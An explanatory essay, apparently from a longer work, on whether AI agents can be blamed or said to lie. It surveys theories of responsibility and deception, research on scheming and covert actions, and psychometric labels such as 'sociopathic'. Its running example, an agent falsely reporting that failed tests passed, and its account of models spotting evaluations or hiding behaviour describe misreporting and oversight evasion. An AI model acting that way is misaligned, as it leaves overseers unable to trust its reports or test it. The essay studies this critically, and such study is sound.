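# Blaming AI systems that are not moral agents: whether the language of responsibility makes sense and whether it helps

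## What blame, responsibility and moral agency mean

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It can open files, write code, run commands and report back. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix some software and test the fix. The agent's final report lists every test as passed, but the programmer finds in the logs that half the tests never ran. She tells a colleague, "The agent lied about the tests," and the colleague immediately understands what she means.

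But "lied" is a word of moral criticism, and most philosophers deny that any current computer system has moral agency, the capacity to understand moral reasons and act on them. This capacity makes someone a proper target of blame. Her sentence raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

When a programmer tells a colleague that an AI agent lied in a summary, we can ask whether the claim is coherent, whether it is true, and whether it is useful. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the term "category mistake" for attributing to a thing a property that nothing of its kind could have. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), an opinion article on AI agents, gives the example of asking whether one number is heavier than another. If programs are not the sort of thing that can lie, the programmer has made a category mistake. If they can lie, the claim may still be false. A lie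 is usually understood to require a belief that the statement is false and an intention to mislead. Something like that may have produced the false summary, or the cause may be a garbled log file. Saying that the agent lied may warn the colleague to check its summaries, but it may also keep both people from asking who let the agent grade its own work. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others, since someone might think the claim coherent, false of this system, and still the quickest warning available.

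### Causing harm, paying for it and being at fault

In English, "to blame" can describe a mere cause as well as a wrongdoer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for a wrecked harbour and a cat that is to blame for a broken vase, yet nobody thinks the hurricane did wrong. Moral blame is a response that holds someone at fault for a wrong, beyond judging that they caused it. Legal liability is a duty to answer for harm in law, often by paying, and it can fall on a party who did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer can owe damages for an employee's carelessness.

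If a courier's brakes fail without warning and the van hits a parked car, the courier caused the damage, and the courier's firm may have to pay for it. Whether anyone is to blame depends on further facts. A mechanic may have passed brakes that were visibly worn, or perhaps no one could have known. The mechanic also had a role responsibility, a duty that came with the job and existed before anything went wrong.

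Almost every list of conditions for being at fault includes control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds a third, free choice. On this account, the person must have had some influence over the outcome, been able to foresee it, and not acted under compulsion. Many philosophers also require sensitivity to moral reasons. Susan Wolf illustrates why with the invented case of JoJo, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. A sadistic dictator raises his son JoJo to be a tyrant like himself. JoJo tortures people, knows he is doing it, and is content to be the kind of man who does. Wolf thinks it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, reject this condition and would blame JoJo anyway.

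If compatibilists are right, the fact that a program only does what its makers built it to do does not by itself exempt it from responsibility. Compatibilists think free will can exist in a world where every event has a prior cause, so a person's act can have such causes and still be that person's own choice. Semler (2025) observes in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that genes, evolution and parents "design" human beings too. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä hold instead that engineering and programming undermine the kind of autonomy moral agency needs.

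Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more exact test in their work on companies and other groups. On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies this test to language models. She allows that one could argue a model meets all three conditions when it produces one text instead of another, but she doubts that it has enough control. A system may be able to represent the judgment that one action is better without being able to bring that action about, and she argues that present systems lack this second ability for many kinds of harm. This objection is stronger against a chatbot that can only produce text than against an agent with permission to run commands.

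### Resentment and the objective attitude

Much recent work on blame starts from P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson set aside the old dispute over free will and looked at how people feel when others treat them well or badly. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me reason to resent him. Similarly, I feel grateful to a person who meant to help me, and much less so to one whose plans happened to benefit me. These feelings are reactions to the goodwill or ill will that an action shows, and philosophers call them reactive attitudes.

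Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. Gary Watson, who developed Strawson's ideas, called them excuses and exemptions. Excuses such as "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" deny only that this injury showed ill will, and still treat the man as a responsible person. An exemption such as "He's only a child" asks us to stop expecting the usual regard from him at all. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards exempt people, seeing them as people to manage, train, treat or avoid. Strawson wrote that you may fight such a person but "cannot quarrel with him". The attitude leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not for resentment or gratitude.

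Engineers already treat a misbehaving model this way. They retrain it, restrict its permissions or withdraw it, without needing to resent it. The programmer's word "lied" belongs to the other attitude, which people take toward each other.

On one reading of Strawson, people are responsible because their communities hold them responsible, and no deeper fact underlies the practice. If so, a society that came to resent its chatbots would make them responsible by doing so, and it could not be mistaken. Critics of Strawson find it unacceptable that any practice of blame could never be mistaken. R. Jay Wallace takes a middle position. He argues that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but that those practices include a commitment to fairness, so we can still ask whether it is fair to blame a given target.

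### Three senses of responsibility

Watson argued that "responsible" conflates at least two ideas, and Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguished three. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own aims or character. An agent is answerable for an act when others can properly ask the agent for its reasons, and accountable when others can properly resent or sanction the agent, or make it repair the harm.

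In the case of the untested software, the logs of several hundred runs might show that the agent skips hard tests and reports a pass when no second program checks the result, but runs them when one does. The false summary would then look less like a glitch and more like the product of a stable aim, getting tasks marked as complete, which is some reason to attribute it to the system. Answerability is doubtful. The agent will give the programmer a fluent explanation if asked, but that explanation may have little to do with the process that produced the summary. Accountability looks more doubtful still. The agent owns nothing with which to compensate anyone, and Robert Sparrow argues that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. If the system also doesn't understand moral demands, it cannot respond to the demand that resentment expresses. On this view, the agent could meet a thin form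 of the test of attributability and still fail the test of accountability completely.

Even the thin form is open to dispute, because Watson had in mind acts that flow from what a person values, and a machine's tendency to finish tasks may not amount to valuing anything. Some philosophers also reject the division itself. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012), a reply to a Shoemaker paper with the same main title, defends a unified account. Philosophers who share Smith's view hold that once an act is attributable to someone in the morally relevant way, nothing more is needed to hold them accountable. On this view, a machine cannot own its acts and yet be exempt from blame, so these philosophers must either set a demanding standard for ownership or accept that some machines can be blamed.

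### What blame is for

Several philosophers try to define blame by what it does. Pamela Hieronymi, Matthew Talbert and others see it as protest, a refusal to let the wrong pass as acceptable treatment. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas, whom Chislenko quotes, think blame is fundamentally a signal of the blamer's commitments, including a commitment to enforce them. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, thought its whole point was to change behaviour, so asking who is responsible means asking on whom a reward or punishment would have its effect. Blame can also lead to repair. In Scanlon's example, his friend Joe makes cruel jokes about him at a party, and blaming Joe includes intending to demand an explanation, a justification or an apology. Michael McKenna compares this process to a conversation in which the wrong is the opening remark, blame is the reply, and an apology or a defence comes next.

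Watson argued that only beings able to take part in moral communication can be morally responsible, because blame aims at communication. Wang examines this "communication argument" in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge* and objects that blame plausibly has several aims, so an argument from one of them cannot settle who qualifies for blame under all of them. Brink and Nelkin (2024) also object to any definition of blame by its function, because people often blame others without ever expressing it, and such blame communicates nothing to anyone.

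Blaming a machine can work as protest or as a signal to bystanders, regardless of what the machine understands. A manager who calls the false test report a lie tells her staff that false reports are unacceptable. However, she could send the same signal by blaming the supplier, who would also hear it. A rebuke typed into a chat may alter the next answer, but lasting change usually comes from retraining, so the incentive that Schlick asks about would take effect mostly on the developer. Repair requires someone who can apologise sincerely, or at least pay. Some writers nonetheless propose blaming AI systems directly, appealing to one or another of these functions.

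### Minds described by what they do

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so that anything with the right causal organisation has them. Pain, on this account, is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and causes wincing, complaint and efforts to make it stop. Because this definition doesn't mention neurons, a functionalist cannot rule out a lying computer on the ground that it is made of silicon, and has to ask whether it has states that function as a belief and as an intention to deceive. Semler applies a similar approach to moral agency itself. She imagines an English-speaking alien, TJ, who arrives on Earth with an unknown physiology, and asks how one would decide whether TJ is a moral agent. She proposes looking for capacities that one could in principle test for and that different materials could support, and argues that consciousness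 is not one of the capacities required. Carissa Véliz, one of the supervisors of the thesis, disagrees. She argues that a computer without sentience may act like a moral agent but is a "moral zombie".

Taking Daniel Dennett's intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational for it to do. One can also predict behaviour from physical laws, as with a volcano, or from design, as with an alarm clock, which one expects to ring at seven because somebody made it for that purpose. People routinely take the intentional stance towards each other, and Dennett was willing to extend it to thermostats. Whether it shows that a thing has beliefs and desires depends on the standard. Semler points out that if the mere possibility of taking the stance were enough, a volcano would count as wanting to spew lava. If the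 stance had to be indispensable, even humans might fail, since a complete account of their neurons could in principle replace it. She settles on usefulness and thinks the language models of 2023 and 2024 fall short, because training data quality and next-word prediction explain a chatbot's false statements better than a desire to deceive does. Newer systems may meet this standard, since a program that works towards a goal for hours and finds another route when one is blocked leaves much more for the intentional stance to explain than a chatbot's factual error.

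Even then, a successful prediction justifies saying that the system "was trying to get the tests marked as passed", but not that it was at fault. Dennett himself would hold a computer responsible only if it also had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. His example of a machine that would qualify was HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

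### How firm the premise is

The majority view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, is that AI systems lack moral agency, but this is not settled. The best-known dissent, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004), argues for a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent needs interactivity (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can change state without one) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its states change), but not free will, mental states or responsibility. Whether something has these three properties depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to track. Morality is then defined by a threshold on those features. For example, a program with all three properties might set drug doses in a hospital, with the maximum safe dose as the threshold. The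 program would be morally good if it always stayed below the maximum and morally evil if it went over even once.

Floridi and Sanders compared such systems to dogs. A search dog can save a life and a badly trained one can wreck a room, and people correct the dog without thinking it morally responsible. They said artificial agents can likewise be "accountable", meaning that people can modify or delete them. This is a much weaker notion than the accountability described above, and it comes close to Strawson's objective attitude. Their motive was practical, because they thought it had become too hard to find a human who could properly answer for what some software does. Andreas Matthias, also in 2004, called this difficulty the responsibility gap.

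Deborah Johnson replied that the proposal cuts computers off from the people who build and use them. She argues that a program's purposes come from its designers and users, and that treating it as an independent moral agent draws attention away from them and leaves open who must deal with it when it goes wrong. Bernd Carsten Stahl argues that computers cannot reason morally because they do not understand the meaning of the information they process. Semler argues that anyone who redefines moral agency to include software must explain why the old concept needed changing, and she finds that such proposals often fail to do so. The dosing program supports her criticism, because calling it evil means only that it exceeded the safe dose, yet the word implies fault elsewhere.

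Semler argues that AI could be a moral agent in principle but that existing systems are not. She divides moral agency into two levels. A deontic moral agent can do wrong, and a responsible moral agent can also be to blame for it. Young children belong only to the lower level, as does Lennie, the mentally impaired farmhand in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who kills without meaning to and half knows that he has done something bad. She argues that present AI systems do not reach even that level, because they have no mental states, and so perform no intentional actions, and because they respond too little to moral reasons. Johnson and Stahl hold that machines are the wrong kind of thing to be moral agents, which would settle the question, whereas Semler's denial rests on missing capacities and so has to be reconsidered as the systems change.

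The word "autonomous" causes confusion throughout this debate because it has two meanings. Engineers call a system "autonomous" when it operates independently, without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers who follow Kant use the word to mean self-governing, which requires a rational being's capacity to act on principles it has reflected on and accepted as its own. Floridi and Sanders use "autonomy" in a sense close to the engineers'. Medsker and Virmani argue that confusing the two meanings can end an inquiry too early, because "autonomous behaviour" sounds like a complete explanation of a failure. If an agent deletes a company's live system, they point out, some person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They also claim that what looks like a machine's decision always results from objectives that people chose. That is hard to reconcile with their own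 remark that no individual fully controls how such behaviour arises. But someone did set the permissions, and an investigator can find out who.

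## Models reported to deceive

AI developers now publish rates of deception by their own models, much as a manufacturer might publish rates of faulty brakes. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), for example, reports research done with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They studied "scheming", which they define as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda.

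Nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, a narrower category they defined as the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task. For example, an agent might report a repair it never made, or omit from its report a fault it found in its own work. The researchers found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

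The researchers then tried to train the behaviour out of the two OpenAI models. They wrote a short set of rules (take no covert actions, report any breach, refuse the task and alert someone if you cannot comply) and taught the models to reason about these rules before acting. Other researchers built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 simulated environments, to test the models in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, both about thirtyfold reductions. Some serious failures remained, though they were rare.

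The improvement was much smaller on a different dataset, which consisted of conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, with prompts that might lead a model to claim, for example, that it had improved a user's code when it had not. The rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2% on this dataset. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods and says it does not fully understand why the fall was smaller. The researchers chose situations in which a false report was likely, so none of these percentages is an estimate of how often an ordinary user receives one. The investigation also predates GPT-5, so its rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

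One possible reason for the gap is that models notice when they are being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed passages about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they inserted such passages. The training had made these passages more frequent, so some of the thirtyfold fall may reflect better recognition of tests. A model may also have only learned to conceal its behaviour better, which would look the same as success from the outside.

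OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who lacks integrity, breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. It hopes its training will lead models to avoid scheming "for the right reasons", which comes close to the definition of moral agency. The measurements don't show that the training achieved this. The trained models quoted the rules in their reasoning, but a person can quote a rule without caring about it. The definition of a covert action also includes the word "deliberate", and whether a false report was deliberate depends on what deception is.

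### Four accounts of deception

Suppose a coding agent runs twelve tests and three fail. It notes the three failures in its written reasoning, which the programmer doesn't normally read, but reports to her that all twelve passed. She believes the report and releases the software. Has the agent deceived her?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying, unlike deceiving, requires a statement to another person and need not succeed, so a person can do either without the other. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving them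 about the hiding place. Someone who packs a suitcase in front of a thief, to make the thief think the house will be empty, deceives without stating anything.

On the traditional account, the agent deceived the programmer only if it believed that three tests had failed and wrote the report to make her think otherwise. The reasoning trace is some evidence of the belief, but weaker evidence of the intention unless it also records a purpose. The definition of lying also requires the speaker to believe that the addressee is a person. If the agent sent the same report to what it believed was a grading program, the report would not be a lie.

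Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, do not require a deceiver to have beliefs or intentions. On their functional definition, a system deceives when it regularly leads others into false beliefs because this serves some goal other than accuracy. Their main example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and conquest, and trained to be largely honest. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England there, and told Germany that it was ready to attack. Because CICERO agreed to the invasion before it made the promise, it cannot have made an honest promise and later changed its plan.

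A single false test report would not meet this definition. The programmer would need to find that such reports recur, and that the aim of getting work accepted explains them better than a failed attempt at accuracy does. She would not need the reasoning trace. But the definition may be too broad. Park and colleagues also count cases in which a model repeats a popular misconception from its training text, because they see the model as imitating text rather than pursuing truth. By that standard, most of a language model's errors could count as deception.

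Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, define deception more narrowly. They look for three signs: the false statement becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs in similar contexts, and it changes what the hearer believes and does. An invented citation that happens to please a user once would not qualify. Their definition assumes nothing about intention, as they say, but it still needs some account of what a model believes, because one of its conditions compares the hearer's belief with the system's own.

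Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues supplied one by defining belief and intention within a causal model of a game, a diagram of which choices and events influence which others. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definitions with a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength, but its enemy sees only whether it defends or retreats. The army scores 2 points if the enemy does not attack. It also scores 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The enemy scores 1 point for attacking a weak army or for not attacking a strong one.

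A weak army that retreats gives itself away, so the enemy attacks and the army scores 1. If it defends, as a strong army would, the enemy holds back and the army scores 2. The enemy's caution is reasonable, since nine in ten defending armies really are strong. Under Ward's definitions:

- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. The enemy therefore believes, falsely, that the weak army is strong.
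- An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would be content to act differently were the outcome guaranteed anyway. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and score 3. It defends, then, in order to prevent the attack.
- An agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the agent does not believe it.

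An engineer could test the coding agent this way by ensuring that the programmer will accept the work whatever the report contains. If the agent then reports the three failures, its earlier false report was aimed at getting her acceptance. If it still reports twelve passes, something else produced the report, perhaps a habit of ending on good news. The experiment is harder to run on a language model than on a toy army, because telling the model that acceptance is certain also changes the text it responds to. For the toy games, Sahbane and colleagues used the definitions to write a program that rejects any strategy it finds to be deceptive, and agents trained under this check learned the best honest strategy. They caution that checking every possible situation may be unworkable in larger problems.

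Biologists need a definition of deception that covers animals with no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) sets out the standard biological definition, which requires a misleading signal that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The philosopher Brian Skyrms made "misleading" precise. The information that a message m carries about a state q is log₂(P(q|m)/P(q)), which measures how far the message changes the probability of that state. A message carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that is not the case or lowers the probability of one that is.

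Suppose the coding agent's work passes all its tests half the time, and its reports of success are correct nine times in ten. A report of success then raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9, which is about 0.85 bits of information. If the tests failed, those 0.85 bits are misinformation. But an honest mistake would misinform the programmer just as much, so the formula alone cannot be used to tell deception from error. Most biologists distinguish them by whether the sender benefits and the receiver loses. Artiga and Paternotte argue instead that a trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform, whether or not anyone gains or loses by it. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends this approach to people, counting behaviour as deceptive if its function is to mislead, even if nobody intended to.

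In animals, such a function usually comes from natural selection. The false flash persists because it misled males in the past. Training can play a similar role for a model. If the people or programs grading a coding agent rewarded reports of success and rarely checked them, false reports would have earned reward by fooling the grader, and the habit would persist for that reason. If the agent instead picked up the habit from training text in which most reports announce success, the report still misleads her but does not have that function. The training records hold the evidence for which explanation is right. The line about three failed tests in the agent's reasoning, which a reader may take as a confession, is central only on the traditional account.

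### Playing a part, or not caring what is true

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. Its training text is full of honest clerks, swindlers and fictional robots, and a prompt can lead it to play any of them. People can then discuss what the character believes and wants, as they would with a character in a novel, without supposing that anything behind the character has those beliefs. On this view, the coding agent may have been continuing a story in which a capable assistant announces that everything works.

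Park and colleagues reply that this does little to change the problem, since a model can learn to adopt deceptive roles and may adopt them unexpectedly. The traditional definition of lying supports their reply. An actor who says on stage that he is dying does not lie, because he does not intend the audience to believe it, but he would be lying if he used the line to convince them that he himself was dying. Unlike a theater audience, a programmer reading a test report has no reason in the situation to discount what she reads.

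In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin raises a different objection. In ordinary role-play, an actor's real intentions explain how the character behaves. Shevlin asks why, if no such actor is behind a chatbot's roles, predictions based on its beliefs and goals succeed so often. One possible answer is that the chatbot resembles "exquisite corpse", the Surrealists' game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, producing a readable story that has no author. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early language models, which drifted between voices, but finds it much less convincing for assistants that keep a stable persona, search the web and take in new information as they work. He notes that Shanahan and his co-authors recognise the difficulty and avoid strong claims about what underlies the roles.

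Others object that a model cannot deceive because it doesn't care about the truth. Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues argue that its false statements are better called "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say when they are indifferent to the truth. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter has no need to track it. Chen and colleagues answer that indifference produces useful falsehoods only by accident, while a deceptive falsehood reliably brings a benefit and recurs because of that benefit.

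Deception and bullshit may not exclude each other, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is dangerous, and many philosophers would say that he deceived her although he held no belief either way. For the coding agent, the two descriptions also predict different behaviour. An agent that reports twelve passes and behaves the same way whatever the test results fits Hicks's description of bullshit. One that attaches the full log after a clean run but omits it after a failed one is responding to the truth, so "bullshit" does not describe it well.

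### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that the evidence justifies such vocabulary yet. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which observers took for a new compound. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded the sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed trainers unknowingly prompting Nim. His famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

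Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and overinterpretation. Their best example is a story about GPT-4, which told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision disability so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Park and colleagues cite this as a model using deception to reach a goal, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers and then reported that models can hide their abilities. One would expect the same result if the models were simply following instructions.

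They also think a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told both to finish a task and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and people read this as resistance to shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better might waver in the same way, but nobody would be alarmed.

Summerfield and colleagues say a system deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. A reasoning trace that records three failed tests seems to show this. They call such traces suggestive but warn against reading them literally. In one experiment, models switched their answers to match a hint, but they mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20 to 30% of cases. Traces can also contain false statements. Shevlin mentions a Claude model, running a small vending business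 in Anthropic's offices, that announced it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. People often describe their plans in writing, and a model trained on that writing will produce similar descriptions whether or not they correspond to anything that controls its behaviour.

Better evidence would come from inside the model. Several groups have tried to build what Park and colleagues call "AI lie detectors", which examine a model's internal activity to predict whether it represents a sentence as true, regardless of what it outputs. If a reliable detector showed that the coding agent represented "all tests passed" as false while reporting it, that would largely meet Summerfield's requirement, though it would not show that the agent intended to deceive.

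The OpenAI and Apollo study appeared two months after this critique and avoids some of the faults. It reports rates across many environments, compares models before and after training, and varies evaluation awareness to test its effect. The environments are still artificial, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in an invented scenario to an actor playing a gangster, since we learn little from his performance about how he behaves at home. The comparison gives good reason to doubt figures from elaborate fictions but less reason to doubt the false test report, because OpenAI describes pretending to have completed a task as among the most common failures in present use.

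### Whether the word is a category mistake

Better experiments would not satisfy someone who thinks that calling a language model deceptive is a category mistake because it only predicts the next word. Shevlin answers with a distinction between levels of description, taken from the vision scientist David Marr. One can describe the human sense of temperature by its purpose, which is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold, by its procedure, which is to compare signals from warm and cold sensors, or by the nerves that carry those signals. All three descriptions can be true together. Likewise, even if "it predicts the next word" correctly describes a model, a description in terms of beliefs may also be correct. If a lower-level description were enough to rule out belief, a complete neuroscience would show that people have no beliefs either.

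Shevlin separates "deep" mental concepts such as nausea, which are tied to particular bodily mechanisms, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which people ascribe mainly on the basis of stable behaviour. Deception in the traditional sense needs only belief and intention, so machines are better candidates for it than for pain or emotion. This defeats a quick argument against machine deception, but it does not show that any machine deceives. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are relations to internal representations with a definite structure. If he was right, a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs and have none.

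Shevlin suggests that belief comes in degrees and along several dimensions. People with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they do not seem to work the consequences into their wider picture of the world, and some philosophers place their state halfway between belief and imagination. A model's states might guide action and combine with other information, as ordinary beliefs do, but many of them vanish when the conversation ends. Shevlin concludes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", but only by setting aside consciousness and the question of what gives a mental state its content. Anyone who thinks belief depends on either can accept his arguments and still deny that the coding agent believed anything.

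The charge of a category mistake is weakest against the biological account. Biologists call a firefly's signal deceptive, though nobody supposes that the firefly intends anything. A defender of the traditional account can reply that biologists use the word in a different sense. Artiga and Paternotte resist separating the two senses because biologists already rely on intuitions about human deceit, and because some animals are borderline cases. Capuchin monkeys, for example, give false alarm calls that draw dominant monkeys away from food, and it is hard to tell whether they do so intentionally.

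### Deceptive without being at fault

Calling a model "deceptive" can be literally true without implying that the model is to blame. On the functional account, the word applies because of a pattern of behaviour; on the formal account, because of a response to changed incentives; and on the biological account, because of a history of selection. None of these involves the capacity to understand moral reasons. Even on the traditional account, deception need not be blameworthy, since someone who lies to the Gestapo about where a Jewish family is hiding deceives them but does no wrong. Bluffing at poker is not wrong either, whether the player is a person or a program such as Meta's Pluribus. A deceiver is at fault only if the deception was wrong and the deceiver was the kind of agent that could have recognised this. Most philosophers deny that present AI systems are agents of this kind.

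The programmer's word "lied" is harder to defend than "deceptive", because lying requires a belief and an intention, and the evidence for these is still indirect. A single false report does not justify even "deceptive". Shevlin thinks labels such as "deceit" are appropriate for AI systems when the labels track stable patterns across contexts, rather than one-off oddities of a conversation. He adds that such labels may not support the more demanding kinds of trust that suit full moral agents.

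Most people who hear a model called deceptive will still hear an accusation, and comparing the model to a trader without integrity encourages them to. The word now also appears in laws about AI, so people who use it have good reason to state which sense they mean and what they measured. The programmer's colleague would learn more from "It reported success after failed tests in 14 of 100 runs, mostly when no one checked the log" than from "it lies", and would have some idea of a remedy. The biological account is useful here because it directs attention to training. If the false reports persist because graders rewarded them without checking, the developer can find out who designed the grading and change it.

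## Models called sociopathic

In January 2023 the neuroscientist Michael Graziano published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* called "Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths". Graziano thinks consciousness helps people understand and get along with one another, so a machine without it would lack the tools to behave considerately. He worried mostly about future machines. Futurism quotes him calling the chatbots of the time "essentially toys", but warning that a sociopathic machine making consequential decisions would be very dangerous.

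Graziano meant a missing capacity, but *Fortune* used "sociopathic" for harmful advice, and Rebeca Hwang used "psychopathic" for abnormal behaviour. In March 2026 *Fortune* ran Matt O'Brien's *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (2026), an Associated Press report on flattering chatbots, under a headline that called their advice "sociopathic". A chatbot that tells selfish users they did nothing wrong gives bad advice, but eagerness to please is not what people usually fear in a sociopath. In September RT en Español's *Experta de Silicon Valley alerta sobre las potenciales "conductas psicopáticas" de la IA* (2026) reported on an interview with Hwang, whom the Russian state broadcaster presents as a Silicon Valley expert. She warned of AI's potential "psychopathic conduct" and said AI had already shown it can do things "we would classify as deviations".

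### What the clinical terms cover

The current diagnosis closest to "sociopath" in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, is antisocial personality disorder, a long-standing pattern of violating other people's rights. A patient must be an adult, have had serious conduct problems before the age of 15, and show at least three of seven signs: lawbreaking, deceit, impulsiveness, aggression, recklessness, irresponsibility and lack of remorse.

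Psychopathy overlaps with this diagnosis but gives more weight to emotion. Assessors usually measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items scored 0, 1 or 2 from an interview and the person's records. Many researchers set the threshold at 30 points out of 40. Several items presuppose a human life, such as juvenile delinquency, many short marriages and revoked parole. A chatbot's transcripts could supply evidence for others, including glib charm, habitual lying, manipulation and refusal to accept responsibility. The items on remorse, shallow emotion and callousness are harder to apply, because assessors infer a person's feelings from a whole history of conduct, and whether a chatbot says "I'm so sorry" is poor evidence of whether it is remorseful or cold.

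The impulsiveness associated with sociopathy also fits models badly. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) contrasts the psychopath, who acts on short-term impulse, with the Machiavellian, who plans ahead and builds a reputation. A model that hid its aims throughout a long task would be closer to the Machiavellian.

Psychopathy is a disputed category even in humans. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, in The Common Reader, discusses a book by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who argues that experiments have refuted or failed to support virtually every claim about psychopathy. If he is right, calling a model a psychopath uses a discredited concept to explain something unfamiliar.

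### Personality tests for machines

The simplest way to make the label measurable is to give a model a questionnaire. The Short Dark Triad measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with 27 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. The results for language models have varied a lot. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) reports high scores on all three traits for GPT-3 and two other early models. In the 2023 assessment, all but one of the models scored at or below the human norm for psychopathy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), models typically scored lower on psychopathy than on the other two traits, but the scores of every model except ChatGPT varied much more than people's do.

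A personality test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) found that self-assessment tests are neither reliable nor valid for language models. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to the tests' assumption that whoever answers can introspect and has stable internal states. A person responding to "I have little sympathy for others" can draw on years of experience. A model has no such experience, though its training data includes many answers to similar questions.

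Newer tests describe a situation and ask the model what to do. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind has also checked a test framework on 18 models. These are better instruments, but they measure a tendency to respond in certain ways, and a tendency to give callous answers may or may not come from anything like callousness.

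### Narrow training and broad malice

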